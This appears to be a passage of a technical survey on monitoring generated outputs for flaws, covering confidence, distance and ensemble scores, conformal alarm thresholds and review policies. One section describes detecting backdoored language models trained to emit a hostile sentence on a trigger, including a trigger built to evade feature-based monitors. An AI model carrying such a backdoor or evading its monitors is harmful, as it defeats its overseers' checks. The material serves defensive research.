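A language model computes a probability for each word as it writes, so a monitor could also read those and do without a classifier. The usual score is the average log-probability of the words:

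(1/*n*) Σ log p(word *t* | all earlier words)

A language model's confidence in text it has generated measures how predictable that text is to the model. Some malformed text raises this confidence instead of lowering it. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) found that a language model tends to give a repeated phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, so a model that falls into a loop becomes more and more confident.

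Suppose a model writes ten normal words with a probability of 0.2 each, then repeats itself for 90 words with a probability of 0.95 each. The average log-probability is −1.61 for the normal part but −0.21 for the whole text, which corresponds to a typical word probability of 0.81. The repetition raises the score far above that of the normal part, and the score keeps rising as the repetition continues. An alarm for low probability would miss this failure, but an alarm for unusually high probability might catch it.

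Shuffled words should have the opposite effect, because each word is hard to predict from those before it. This could make the score better at detecting shuffled text than the classifiers from 2021, which largely ignored word order. But a generator seldom produces words to which it assigns a very low probability, so its own probabilities may be a poor guide to its mistakes. A different language model could score the text instead, although repetition would also be easy for it to predict.

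A model can assign a high probability to a false statement if it is a common misconception, and a low probability to a correct but unusual phrase because there were many other ways to say the same thing.

Asking the generator how sure it is doesn't reliably identify flawed outputs. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models got worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence, despite answering a reasonable number of questions correctly. Two models beat the human tester. More reasoning and larger size generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

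Training can make a model's stated confidence less reliable on unfamiliar questions without changing how often the model is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained a model on questions that required combining several facts, and rewarded it only for correct answers. On six other sets of questions, accuracy stayed about the same but calibration got worse. When the reward also depended on how well the stated confidence matched the result, calibration on those six sets became better than before training, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

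## Signals that can supplement confidence

In many of the image and text tests, confidence stayed high on flawed outputs. One reason is that MSP reduces hundreds of features to a single number, so the features can change a lot while MSP hardly changes. A monitor can recover some of the lost information by using the features directly, measuring disagreement between several networks, or training on examples of flaws.

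### What a single number leaves out

At any point in a classifier's feature space, MSP increases fastest in one direction, and a small step at right angles to that direction leaves it almost unchanged. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so, as Shin and Kim point out, small changes in the other 767 directions barely affect MSP.

This statement is local, meaning that it holds only for small changes around one particular picture. For a picture with the logits (3, 0, 0), raising the second logit twice as much as the first is a sideways step:

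| Logits | MSP |
|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.909 |
| (3.05, 0.1, 0) | 0.909 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.867 |
| (5, 4, 0) | 0.727 |

The small step has no visible effect, but moving much further in the same direction lowers MSP considerably. The sideways directions also differ from picture to picture. The figure of 767 therefore doesn't imply that MSP misses nearly all flaws. Any signal that adds to MSP must still vary in those directions, and only experiments can show which of them are useful.

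Some networks also have directions in which the features can move any distance without changing any logit. ResNet-50 has at least 1,048 independent directions of this kind, because it computes 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits for ImageNet. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that used such directions to alter images heavily while the classifier stayed confident. ViT-B/16 has fewer features than classes, so its logits can keep all the information in the features, and the loss comes from reducing the logits to one probability.

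### Distance from the training examples

The most direct way to use the features is to measure how far a new picture's features are from those of the training pictures. *OpenOOD* showed that the ranking of such scores depends heavily on the network.

Mahalanobis distance compares a picture with the average of each class. If μ is the average of the features φ(*x*) for class *c*, the squared distance is

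*D*² = (φ(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the features vary and how they vary together. Dividing by it makes a given distance count for more in directions where normal pictures vary little. Suppose a class has two unrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture 2 units from the average on the first feature has a squared distance of (2 / 2)², or 1, while a picture 2 units from the average on the second has a squared distance of (2 / 0.5)², or 16. The score is the distance to the nearest class, and a large value is suspicious.

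*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures this distance at every layer of the network. Before each measurement, it changes the picture slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class. It then combines the distances from all layers using fitted weights. Later comparisons often use only the last layer.

Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a smooth oval cloud (a Gaussian distribution). Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on a classifier's features and found that the classes did not have this shape. Their alternative, which assumes no particular shape, rescales every list of features to length 1, measures the distance from the new picture to each training picture, and uses the *k*-th smallest distance as the score (the 50th for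 CIFAR-10). They set the threshold using only normal pictures.

They compared the scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC:

| Unfamiliar pictures | MSP | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN digits | 91.3% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| LSUN scenes | 93.8% | 73.6% | 96.8% |
| iSUN scenes | 92.1% | 98.6% | 95.5% |
| Textures | 88.5% | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| Places365 scenes | 88.6% | 69.6% | 89.9% |

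The nearest-neighbour score beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) on all five collections, while Mahalanobis distance was best on two and far behind MSP on two others. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal pictures, MSP missed an average of 58% of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance and 29% for nearest neighbours. Training the network to place pictures of the same class close together in feature space reduced the nearest-neighbour miss rate to 11%, so the features matter at least as much as the choice of score.

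No distance measure can separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones if their features overlap. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features fell almost entirely among the cats' features, and Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Even when the features contain a difference, irrelevant features can obscure it. Li and colleagues looked at the unfamiliar pictures in advance and kept only the feature directions that best distinguished them. This raised Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. But with one vision transformer, the directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Tuning a distance score on examples of one flaw could therefore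 make it worse at detecting others.

#### ViM's residual

ViM combines the logits with the length of the residual, which is the part of an image's features outside the directions in which the features of training images vary most.

The method then treats the residual as the logit of an extra class for unfamiliar pictures. Because residuals and logits have different scales, it multiplies *r* by a constant α, which is the average maximum logit of training pictures divided by their average residual. The score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

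ViM = exp(α*r*) / (Σ exp(*z*ᵢ) + exp(α*r*))

Suppose the average maximum logit is 4 and the average residual is 10, so α is 0.4. A picture with the logits (4, 1, 0) has an MSP of 0.94 whatever its residual, but its ViM score changes:

| Residual | Extra logit | ViM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.98 |

Larger ordinary logits lower the score, so ViM ranks pictures in the same order as α*r* minus the log-sum-exp energy. Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, a large convolutional network, with four collections of unfamiliar pictures. ViM's average AUROC was 90.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best existing score. In tests by Li and colleagues, ViM and a simple sum of MSP and Mahalanobis distance did well on Textures, but neither consistently beat its components on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

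### Adding distance to confidence

Distance scores do much worse at catching the classifier's own wrong answers. Shin and Kim found that much of what a distance score measures is how clearly a picture belongs to one class, which MSP already reflects. Comparing a picture with its predicted class instead of with all training pictures raised a distance score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 5.6 points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with MSP.

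Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the directions that mainly separate the classes and looks at what is left:

1. Collect the features of the training pictures that the classifier labels correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most.
2. For a new picture, subtract the average features and remove those 512 directions. With ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual in the other 256 directions.
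3. Measure the distance from this residual to those of the correctly labelled training pictures in the predicted class, and take the 100th smallest.
4. Convert the distance and MSP to percentiles, using correctly classified validation pictures as the reference. A distance percentile *s*ᵣ of 0.01 means that only 1% of those pictures were further from their class, and an MSP percentile *s*ₘ of 0.01 means that only 1% had an MSP as low.
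5. Combine the two percentiles into one score, where low values are suspicious:

*S* = *w* ln *s*ₘ + (1 − *w*) ln *s*ᵣ

CANARY sets the weight *w* using ordinary validation images, so it needs no unfamiliar or damaged ones. The weight was 0.95 for ViT-B/16, whose MSP was already good, and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose MSP was weaker.

For example, a picture might have an MSP percentile of 0.40 and a very unusual residual, with a percentile of 0.01. At an MSP weight of 0.70, it ranks like a picture with a typical residual (0.50) and an MSP percentile of 0.07. At a weight of 0.95, the equivalent MSP percentile is 0.33, so the unusual residual has much less effect.

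Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 altered versions of ImageNet each. Of these, 75 applied 15 types of damage at five strengths. The other two were ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. The table gives the average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones on three of the networks:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
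|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.37% | 85.31% | 83.18% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.31% | 80.70% | 77.56% |
| Nearest neighbours | 49.39% | 52.51% | 68.37% |
| ViM | 70.69% | 77.61% | 75.38% |
| CANARY | 85.45% | 85.76% | 84.06% |

CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of the 385 tests by excess AURC, which is AURC minus the lowest value possible at the classifier's accuracy. It did so in 379 tests by AUROC, with a largest loss of 0.02 points. SIRC, which uses a residual that ignores the predicted class, matched or beat MSP in only 289 tests and lost up to 3.9 points of AUROC.

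The gains were small, however, and were larger where MSP alone performed worse. The average gain was 0.08 points for ViT-B/16 and 0.88 for EfficientNet-B4. A second ViT-B/16, which differed only in its final stage of training and had a weaker MSP, gained 0.42 points. The biggest improvement for EfficientNet-B4 was on ImageNet-R, where AUROC rose from 81.3% to 84.1%. The extra time and storage are also small, at about 50 microseconds per picture and 0.6 gigabytes of stored features for ViT-B/16.

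A malformed hand with the correct label would count as normal in these tests, but the distance might still help catch it, because it is measured from good examples of the same class. However, Shin and Kim did not test generated images, and they acknowledge that CANARY can't catch a picture whose features are typical of the wrong class. A well-drawn hand with the wrong number of fingers would probably look typical too.

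### Disagreement within an ensemble

A monitor can also run the same output through several separately trained networks and check whether they agree. The networks tend to agree on familiar pictures because the training data push them towards the same answer. On unfamiliar pictures, the training data may not determine the answer, so networks with different random starting points can give different answers.

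The confidence of the averaged answer mixes this disagreement with each network's own doubt. Entropy can separate the two:

entropy of the average answer = average entropy of the answers + disagreement

Suppose two networks classify a picture as "cat" or "dog". If both give each answer a probability of 0.5, their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it from uncertainty within each network's prediction. If one gives "cat" 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, the average prediction is the same, but each network's entropy is only 0.20, so disagreement between them accounts for the other 0.49. In the first case the picture may simply be ambiguous, while in the second the training data didn't determine the answer.

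Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of ten networks stayed better calibrated than single networks on damaged pictures. Li and colleagues argue, however, that disagreement among networks is the wrong measure of unfamiliarity because it reflects uncertainty about which network best fits the training data. More training data reduces that uncertainty, and with unlimited data the disagreement would vanish, although unfamiliar pictures would still exist.

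One experiment used a Bayesian last layer to classify pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks from ResNet-18 features. As the number of training examples grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed, and the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures, until its performance was close to that of an ordinary last layer. All the plausible versions of the layer shared the same features, so networks trained separately from scratch might keep disagreeing for longer. The result is still a reason to recheck an alarm based on ensemble disagreement after retraining on more data, since its signal may have weakened even if the classifier has become more accurate.

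### Training on unfamiliar or flawed examples

The signals so far come from classifiers that have seen only normal data. Outlier exposure instead adds unfamiliar examples to the training and teaches the classifier to be unsure about them. The penalty for a classifier with *K* classes has two parts:

average of −log *p*(right class) over normal examples + α × average of −(1/*K*) Σ log *p*ᵢ over outliers

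The second part is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. The constant α sets how much this part counts, and Li and colleagues set α to 0.5.

Researchers trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using a separate collection of photographs as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection of new categories in most collections, but not in MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from the outlier photographs. It also made the classifier less accurate on normal pictures. Accuracy fell by more than 10% under covariate shift, when pictures of familiar categories came from other collections or had added damage.

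A classifier trained to be unsure about a wide range of inputs may also become unsure about unflawed pictures in unfamiliar styles. This could be a serious drawback for an output monitor, because generated pictures of familiar things come in many styles. Li and colleagues measured accuracy rather than false alarms, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

#### An "other" class

Outlier exposure still forces the classifier to choose among its normal categories, while an added class, like Shah's "none of these", lets it reject an input. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". On the remaining categories of CIFAR-100, it correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

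The test was hard because training included only two kinds of "other". Shah's added class performed almost perfectly, perhaps because its examples were more varied or closer to the test images. Li and colleagues conclude that an added class works when its examples share some structure and represent the inputs the classifier will later receive. They consider this unrealistic for cases such as self-driving cars, where each unexpected input is different.

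This approach may suit flaws in generated outputs better. Image generators repeat certain mistakes, so a developer can list many of them and collect or create examples, as Qin and colleagues did for malformed hands.

### Detectors under new lighting and framing

Factories that inspect products by camera face a similar problem. They have many pictures of good products but few of faulty ones, so most of their detectors score a picture by its distance from normal examples. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) tests how well this works when the lighting or framing changes.

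They used MVTec LOCO, a benchmark with five types of product, and looked only at logical anomalies, which are missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. In one product, for example, each of 15 compartments should hold exactly one pushpin. Extra pins are like extra fingers in that each part can be perfect while the whole is wrong.

Efe and Temizel left some test pictures unchanged, darkened others by up to 60%, and shrank others by up to 15% within the frame. None of these changes makes a good product faulty. The table gives AUROC on the original pictures and on the mixture, then splits the loss into two parts:

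| Detector | Original pictures | Mixed conditions | Points lost within a condition | Points lost by mixing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.5% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The four existing detectors lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points, and the two that did best on the original pictures lost the most. SALAD's scores mostly shifted with lighting and framing, and separate thresholds could correct that shift, while CSAD mostly lost the ability to tell good products from faulty ones.

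Generated images vary far more in lighting and framing than images from a factory camera. A monitor that measures an image's distance from a collection of good images could therefore raise many false alarms on good images that are lit or framed differently.

#### A classifier trained on edited pictures

Efe and Temizel train a flaw detector on artificial faults. A person writes a short description of each product, and the language model GPT-5 proposes 20 faults it could have. GPT-5 also writes an editing instruction for each fault, such as adding a second pushpin to one compartment. The image editor Gemini 3 Pro Image applies one instruction to each normal picture. People then check the results with help from a vision-language model and discard failed edits.

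The final classifier has one category for each type of fault and one or more for normal products. Juice bottles, for example, need several normal categories because each juice has its own fruit icon. With a single category, the classifier might learn that every juice and every icon is normal and miss a mismatch between them. The anomaly score is the total probability outside the normal categories:

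*s*(*x*) = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ, summed over the normal categories

The version in the table had no brightness or zoom changes in its training but lost only 0.7 points, so training on the test conditions can't explain its stability. Efe and Temizel suggest that it is more stable because it learned to compare good and faulty products under the same conditions, but they did not isolate the cause. Other changes in its training, such as blur and noise, may also have helped.

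When conditions do not change, the remedy does worse than some alternatives. Even a version trained with brightness and zoom changes reached only 94.9% on the original pictures, below both CSAD and SALAD. The study simulated only two kinds of change and did not report separate results for real faults missing from the language model's list. Its test pictures were photographs of real products, so the results for generated pictures could differ.

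### Unusual internal processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produced through an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested a way to do this without interpreting the model's features. The method needs a small trusted set of examples that the model is known to process normally.

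The method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and, after each one, records the model's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input, treating the model's original answer to the new input as correct. It then checks whether the losses rise and fall together. If the model relies on a part of the network that responds to wings to classify two airplane pictures, weakening that part should raise the loss on both. If the model labeled a picture "airplane" because of a hidden checkerboard pattern, the loss on that picture should change differently, so the method treats low correlation with the trusted examples as a warning.

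Most of the tests used backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues rated defences from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for stopping attacks and lower ratings for losing accuracy on normal images. Their method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. They chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, so a monitor that had to set its threshold in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

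They also trained language models to answer normally until a trigger made them write a hostile sentence, a clear case of text that is out of place. These are the AUROCs for four versions of Gemma 2, a small language model:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best other feature-based method | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 77.9% | 83.4% | 99.9% |
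| The same tag, after 4,096 examples | 94.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| A biography that suggests a software engineer | 55.4% | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| A trigger trained to leave the features looking normal | 66.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

The advantage over Mahalanobis distance was largest on the last two, where the trigger was subtle or the attacker had disguised its effect on the features. A smaller experiment also separated unfamiliar and adversarial pictures from normal ones, but Keenan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

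However, a flawed output does not always come from an unusual process. If an image generator regularly draws six fingers in the same way that it draws five, the process is normal for that generator and the method may not flag it. The method is better suited to rare behaviour with a separate cause. It also needs repeated runs and gradient calculations, while most feature-based scores need only one run per input. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a feature-based monitor to pick out suspicious cases and their own method to check them.

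## Setting and checking an alarm in an output monitor

Whichever score a monitor uses, developers must choose a threshold below which it raises an alarm. They usually have many good outputs but few flawed ones, and they can't know which flaws a generator will produce next. They can still set the threshold by its false-alarm rate, which depends only on the good outputs.

### A threshold from sound outputs alone

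The simplest method is to score a calibration set, which is a collection of sound outputs that the classifier did not train on, and to flag anything that would fall among its lowest 5%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values*, make this exact. If the calibration set has *n* outputs and low scores are suspicious, the conformal p-value of a new output is

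*p* = (1 + number of calibration outputs that score no higher than the new one) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose a developer has 999 pictures without flaws, and 19 of them score no higher than a new picture. The new picture's p-value is (19 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.02, so an alarm set to go off at 0.05 or below would flag it.

If the new picture is sound and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the lowest 50 is at most 5%. This limit holds for any classifier and any score, even a badly calibrated one. But it doesn't show how well the alarm will catch flaws, since even a score made of random numbers would meet it.

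The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Nineteen sound outputs are enough to get a p-value of 0.05, but the alarm then flags anything that scores below the lowest of the 19. If all 19 happen to score well, that threshold flags too many sound outputs. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a study of alarms for AI agents, calculates that it takes at least 59 independent sound cases to be 95% sure of keeping the rate within 5%.

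#### When the limit fails

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration outputs and the new sound outputs were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new generator or a change in what users ask for breaks this assumption. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a correction that reweights the calibration outputs. If paintings made up 10% of the calibration set but are now 20% of requests, each calibration painting counts double and each of the other pictures counts slightly less. The developer has to know or estimate how the mix has changed. The correction also requires that every kind of output that now arrives was possible before, because a completely new style has no calibration examples to reweight.

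The calibration set may also contain flawed pictures that nobody noticed. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), this usually makes an alarm go off too rarely. Suppose 30 of 1,000 supposedly sound pictures are flawed and have the lowest scores. A threshold set to flag the lowest 50, or 5%, then flags only 20 of the 970 sound pictures, about 2%, and misses more flaws than it should. If the flawed pictures score higher than the sound ones, false alarms can rise instead.

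A coarse score may leave no usable threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if 8% of sound outputs share the most suspicious score possible, an alarm must either flag all of them or flag nothing. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested warnings that an AI agent was about to fail, and 25 of its 48 monitor runs never raised an alert at a 10% limit for this reason. A judge that rates pictures from 1 to 5 could easily have the same problem.

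A false alarm also becomes more likely when a monitor checks several outputs for one request. If each of four pictures has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 18.5%. Gao avoided this by setting thresholds for whole groups of ten attempts at a task, but thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases. One of the scores had an AUROC of 92% but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at its 5% threshold.

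#### An example with repetition loops

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) set thresholds this way for a common malformation in text, a loop in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They allowed alarms on at most 5% of the healthy responses in a validation set, then tested the alarms on new responses from three models.

One alarm sounded when a model's recent words had unusually high average probability. It caught between 94% and 100% of repetition loops, with false-alarm rates of 3.3% to 5.2%. This supports the earlier suggestion that high confidence can signal repetition. However, the median first alarm came 347 to 945 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the loop began, so the alarm could be used to discard a bad response but rarely to prevent one.

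The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise an approaching loop. On new responses from familiar sources, the probes' false-alarm rates were 4.5% to 5.6%, close to the intended 5%. On two sources absent from both training and calibration, the simpler probe for Llama raised the alarm before the loop in only 20% of the cases it flagged, down from 59%. The probes' false-alarm rates on these two sources were below 1%, so a developer who watched only that measure would have thought the monitor had improved.

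### How often an alarm is right

When flaws are rare, even a threshold that works as intended can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of a generator's 100,000 outputs are flawed, and the threshold flags 5% of the sound outputs and 40% of the flawed ones. That is a slightly better detection rate than MSP had on unfamiliar pictures in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The monitor would still raise 4,950 false alarms and only 400 correct ones.

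The alarm goes off for 4,950 of the 99,000 sound outputs and 400 of the 1,000 flawed ones, so only 7.5% of the 5,350 alarms are correct. The other 600 flawed outputs pass the monitor. They make up about 0.63% of the outputs that pass, only a modest drop from the 1% flaw rate among all outputs.

The next table varies the share of flawed outputs and the share of flaws missed, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%:

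| Outputs that are flawed | Flaws missed | Alarms | Alarms that are right | Flaw rate among passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 5,350 | 7.5% | 0.63% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 5,035 | 0.8% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 60% | 8,500 | 47% | 6.6% |
| 1% | 10% | 5,850 | 15% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0% | 5,950 | 17% | 0% |
| 1% | 95% | 5,000 | 1% | 1% |

Even a detector that caught every flaw would be wrong in five out of six alarms, because it would still raise the 4,950 false alarms. To get a larger share of alarms right, a developer has to lower the false-alarm rate, which usually means missing more flaws. The last row shows an alarm that sounds at random.

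Precision, the share of alarms that are right, can therefore be far higher in a test than in use. On a test set where half the outputs are flawed, the alarm in the first row would be right 89% of the time. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict harmful behaviour by language models, corrects for this by reporting precision as if 8% of cases were harmful. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its alarms are right. At that base rate, a monitor that misses exactly 25% meets the precision requirement only if its false-alarm rate is at most about 2.8%.

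A developer can also directly limit the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values can do this on average across a batch of outputs. With the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, flagging 400 of 100,000 outputs with at most 10% false alarms requires p-values no higher than 0.1 × 400 / 100,000, or 0.0004. The calibration set then needs at least 2,499 sound outputs, since a smaller one can't produce a p-value that low. A weak score may catch very few flawed outputs at such a strict threshold. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) extends this approach with a limit that holds at all thresholds at once, so a developer can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

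### Blocking, review and queues

Whether 7.5% is good enough depends on what happens after the alarm. Let *g* be the gain from acting on a flawed output and *c* the cost of acting on a sound one. Acting is worthwhile when precision is above

*c* / (*c* + *g*)

An alarm may need high precision before it is worth acting on automatically. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) studied an alarm that inserts a marker of doubt into a language model's reasoning to make it reconsider. When the marker followed a sound step, it made 13.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct solutions wrong with one prompt and 22.8% with another. The alarm would have needed to be right at least 56% to 59% of the time to do more good than harm. Blocking an output and generating another may do less damage, but in the running example it would discard 4,950 sound outputs to stop 400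 flawed ones.

Human review can be worthwhile at a much lower precision. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer-service system that drafts replies and sends suspicious ones to a senior agent. If an error that reaches the customer costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42, as the paper assumes, review breaks even at a precision of 0.8%. At those costs, the 4,950 false alarms in the running example would cost about $2,080, while the 400 catches would save $20,000. The savings estimate assumes that the reviewer recognises every flaw, but the annotators who judged early generated pictures often missed some.

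A monitor can also rank outputs from most to least suspicious instead of using a fixed threshold. Reviewers work down the list until they run out of time. This suits a team with a fixed number of hours, but it only helps if flawed outputs tend to rank higher than sound ones.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) studies a similar question for ranked systems, such as film recommenders, that can act on their confident decisions and abstain from the rest. It proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy among the accepted decisions if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are ranges of scores where decisions are right more often than those with higher scores.

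Suppose equal numbers of outputs score below 0.5, between 0.5 and 0.8, and above 0.8, and that 80%, 95% and 90% of them are sound, respectively. With a threshold of 0.5, 92.5% of the passed outputs are sound. Raising the threshold to 0.8 rejects the middle group, which has the highest share of sound outputs, and lowers the figure to 90%. MediaPipe's pose confidence may also have a range where higher scores go with worse outputs, since it was higher on average for untouched malformed hands than for the same hands after most repairs.

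Doku found no inversions in a test on 10,000 hospital cases, where a program assigned patients to types of care. The program was right in 35% of all cases. Its confidence was at least 0.6 in 8% of cases, and it was right in 86% of those. Its confidence was at least 0.95 in only 0.9% of cases, and it was right in 98.6% of those. Abstaining below these thresholds made the accepted decisions reliable but left nearly all cases for people to decide.

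Film ratings that changed over time gave a different result. Doku measured confidence by how many earlier ratings the system had for the user and the film. Holding back the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but holding back 25% raised it to 1.035. Resetting the thresholds on recent ratings didn't help, because a count of old ratings contains no information about whether someone's taste has changed. Disagreement among five models was a better signal, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001. These differences are small and come from one dataset, but a hand detector that ignores which arm a hand is on should have the same limit.

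### Watching whole batches

A confidence score that is normal for one output can justify an alarm when it is the average of many. Suppose a classifier's confidence on unflawed pictures averages 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A single picture scoring 0.88 is ordinary. But the average over 1,000 independent pictures should have a standard deviation of only about 0.003, so an average of 0.88 is strong evidence that something has changed.

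A drop in the average doesn't show which pictures are flawed, or whether any are, because users may have started asking for paintings. A rare flaw can also become more common without changing the average noticeably. If the share of flawed pictures grows from 1% to 3% and flawed pictures score 0.1 lower than sound ones, the average falls by 0.002, which is less than its normal variation.

Conformal p-values offer another check because they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when outputs are sound and their source is unchanged. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) uses departures from this pattern to locate when a stream of data changed. Combining the p-values requires care because they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that a standard combined test can have a false-alarm rate of 20.5% when the intended rate is 5%.

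#### Average thresholded confidence

A developer may also want to know how many more mistakes the classifier is making on the new batch, without labelling any of it. Average confidence is an obvious estimate of accuracy, but it is usually too optimistic after a shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works in three steps:

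1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled examples from the old source. Suppose it is 10%.
2. Find the threshold that the same share of those examples score below. Suppose 10% have a confidence below 0.7.
3. Count the share of the new batch below that threshold. If 25% of the new outputs score below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 25%.

The examples below 0.7 don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. The method only needs the two shares to stay equal when the data change. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old source. The Living-17 classifiers sort pictures into 17 categories of living things:

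| Change in the data | Average confidence | ATC with MSP | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 8.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, familiar types | 10.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new types in the same categories | 26.1 | 14.5 | 11.4 |

ATC clearly outperformed average confidence in all four cases, but it was still off by more than 11 points when the categories included new types of animal or plant. A flaw detector could be in a similar situation if a generator starts to produce a new kind of flaw.

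Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of change, because the right answers can change while the inputs stay the same. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a simulated example of this. In practice, a shop might change its prices while its chatbot keeps quoting the old ones. The text and the classifier's scores would look the same as before, but the answers would be wrong.

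Even a perfect estimate of the classifier's error rate would measure the classifier's mistakes, not the generator's. A hand detector's error rate could stay at zero while the generator produces more six-fingered hands, because the detector is still correct when it labels them as hands.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas et al., 2026) presents MOVAL, one of two 2026 methods that build on ATC. MOVAL calibrates each class separately and combines several scores. Classifiers tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so separate calibration could matter for a flaw detector that sees few flaws. MOVAL reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

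*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, which compares the classifier's answers with a blend of its own predictions and those of a second, broadly trained model. FRAP's average error over 18 tests was 6.5 points, compared with 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for COTT. It wasn't reliably better, though, and on handwritten digits it was off by 12.4 points, while plain average confidence was off by 2.0. When the researchers replaced the second model with random predictions, the average error was still 8.1 points, so much of FRAP's advantage over average confidence doesn't come from what the second model has learned.

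### Checks that need labels

People have to inspect some outputs, because unlabelled scores can't show how well a monitor works. Before using a monitor, a developer should test it separately on each kind of flaw that matters. A monitor that finds every melted hand but no extra fingers could still have an overall catch rate of 90%. Each test also needs enough examples, because a monitor that catches all of 30 six-fingered hands could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

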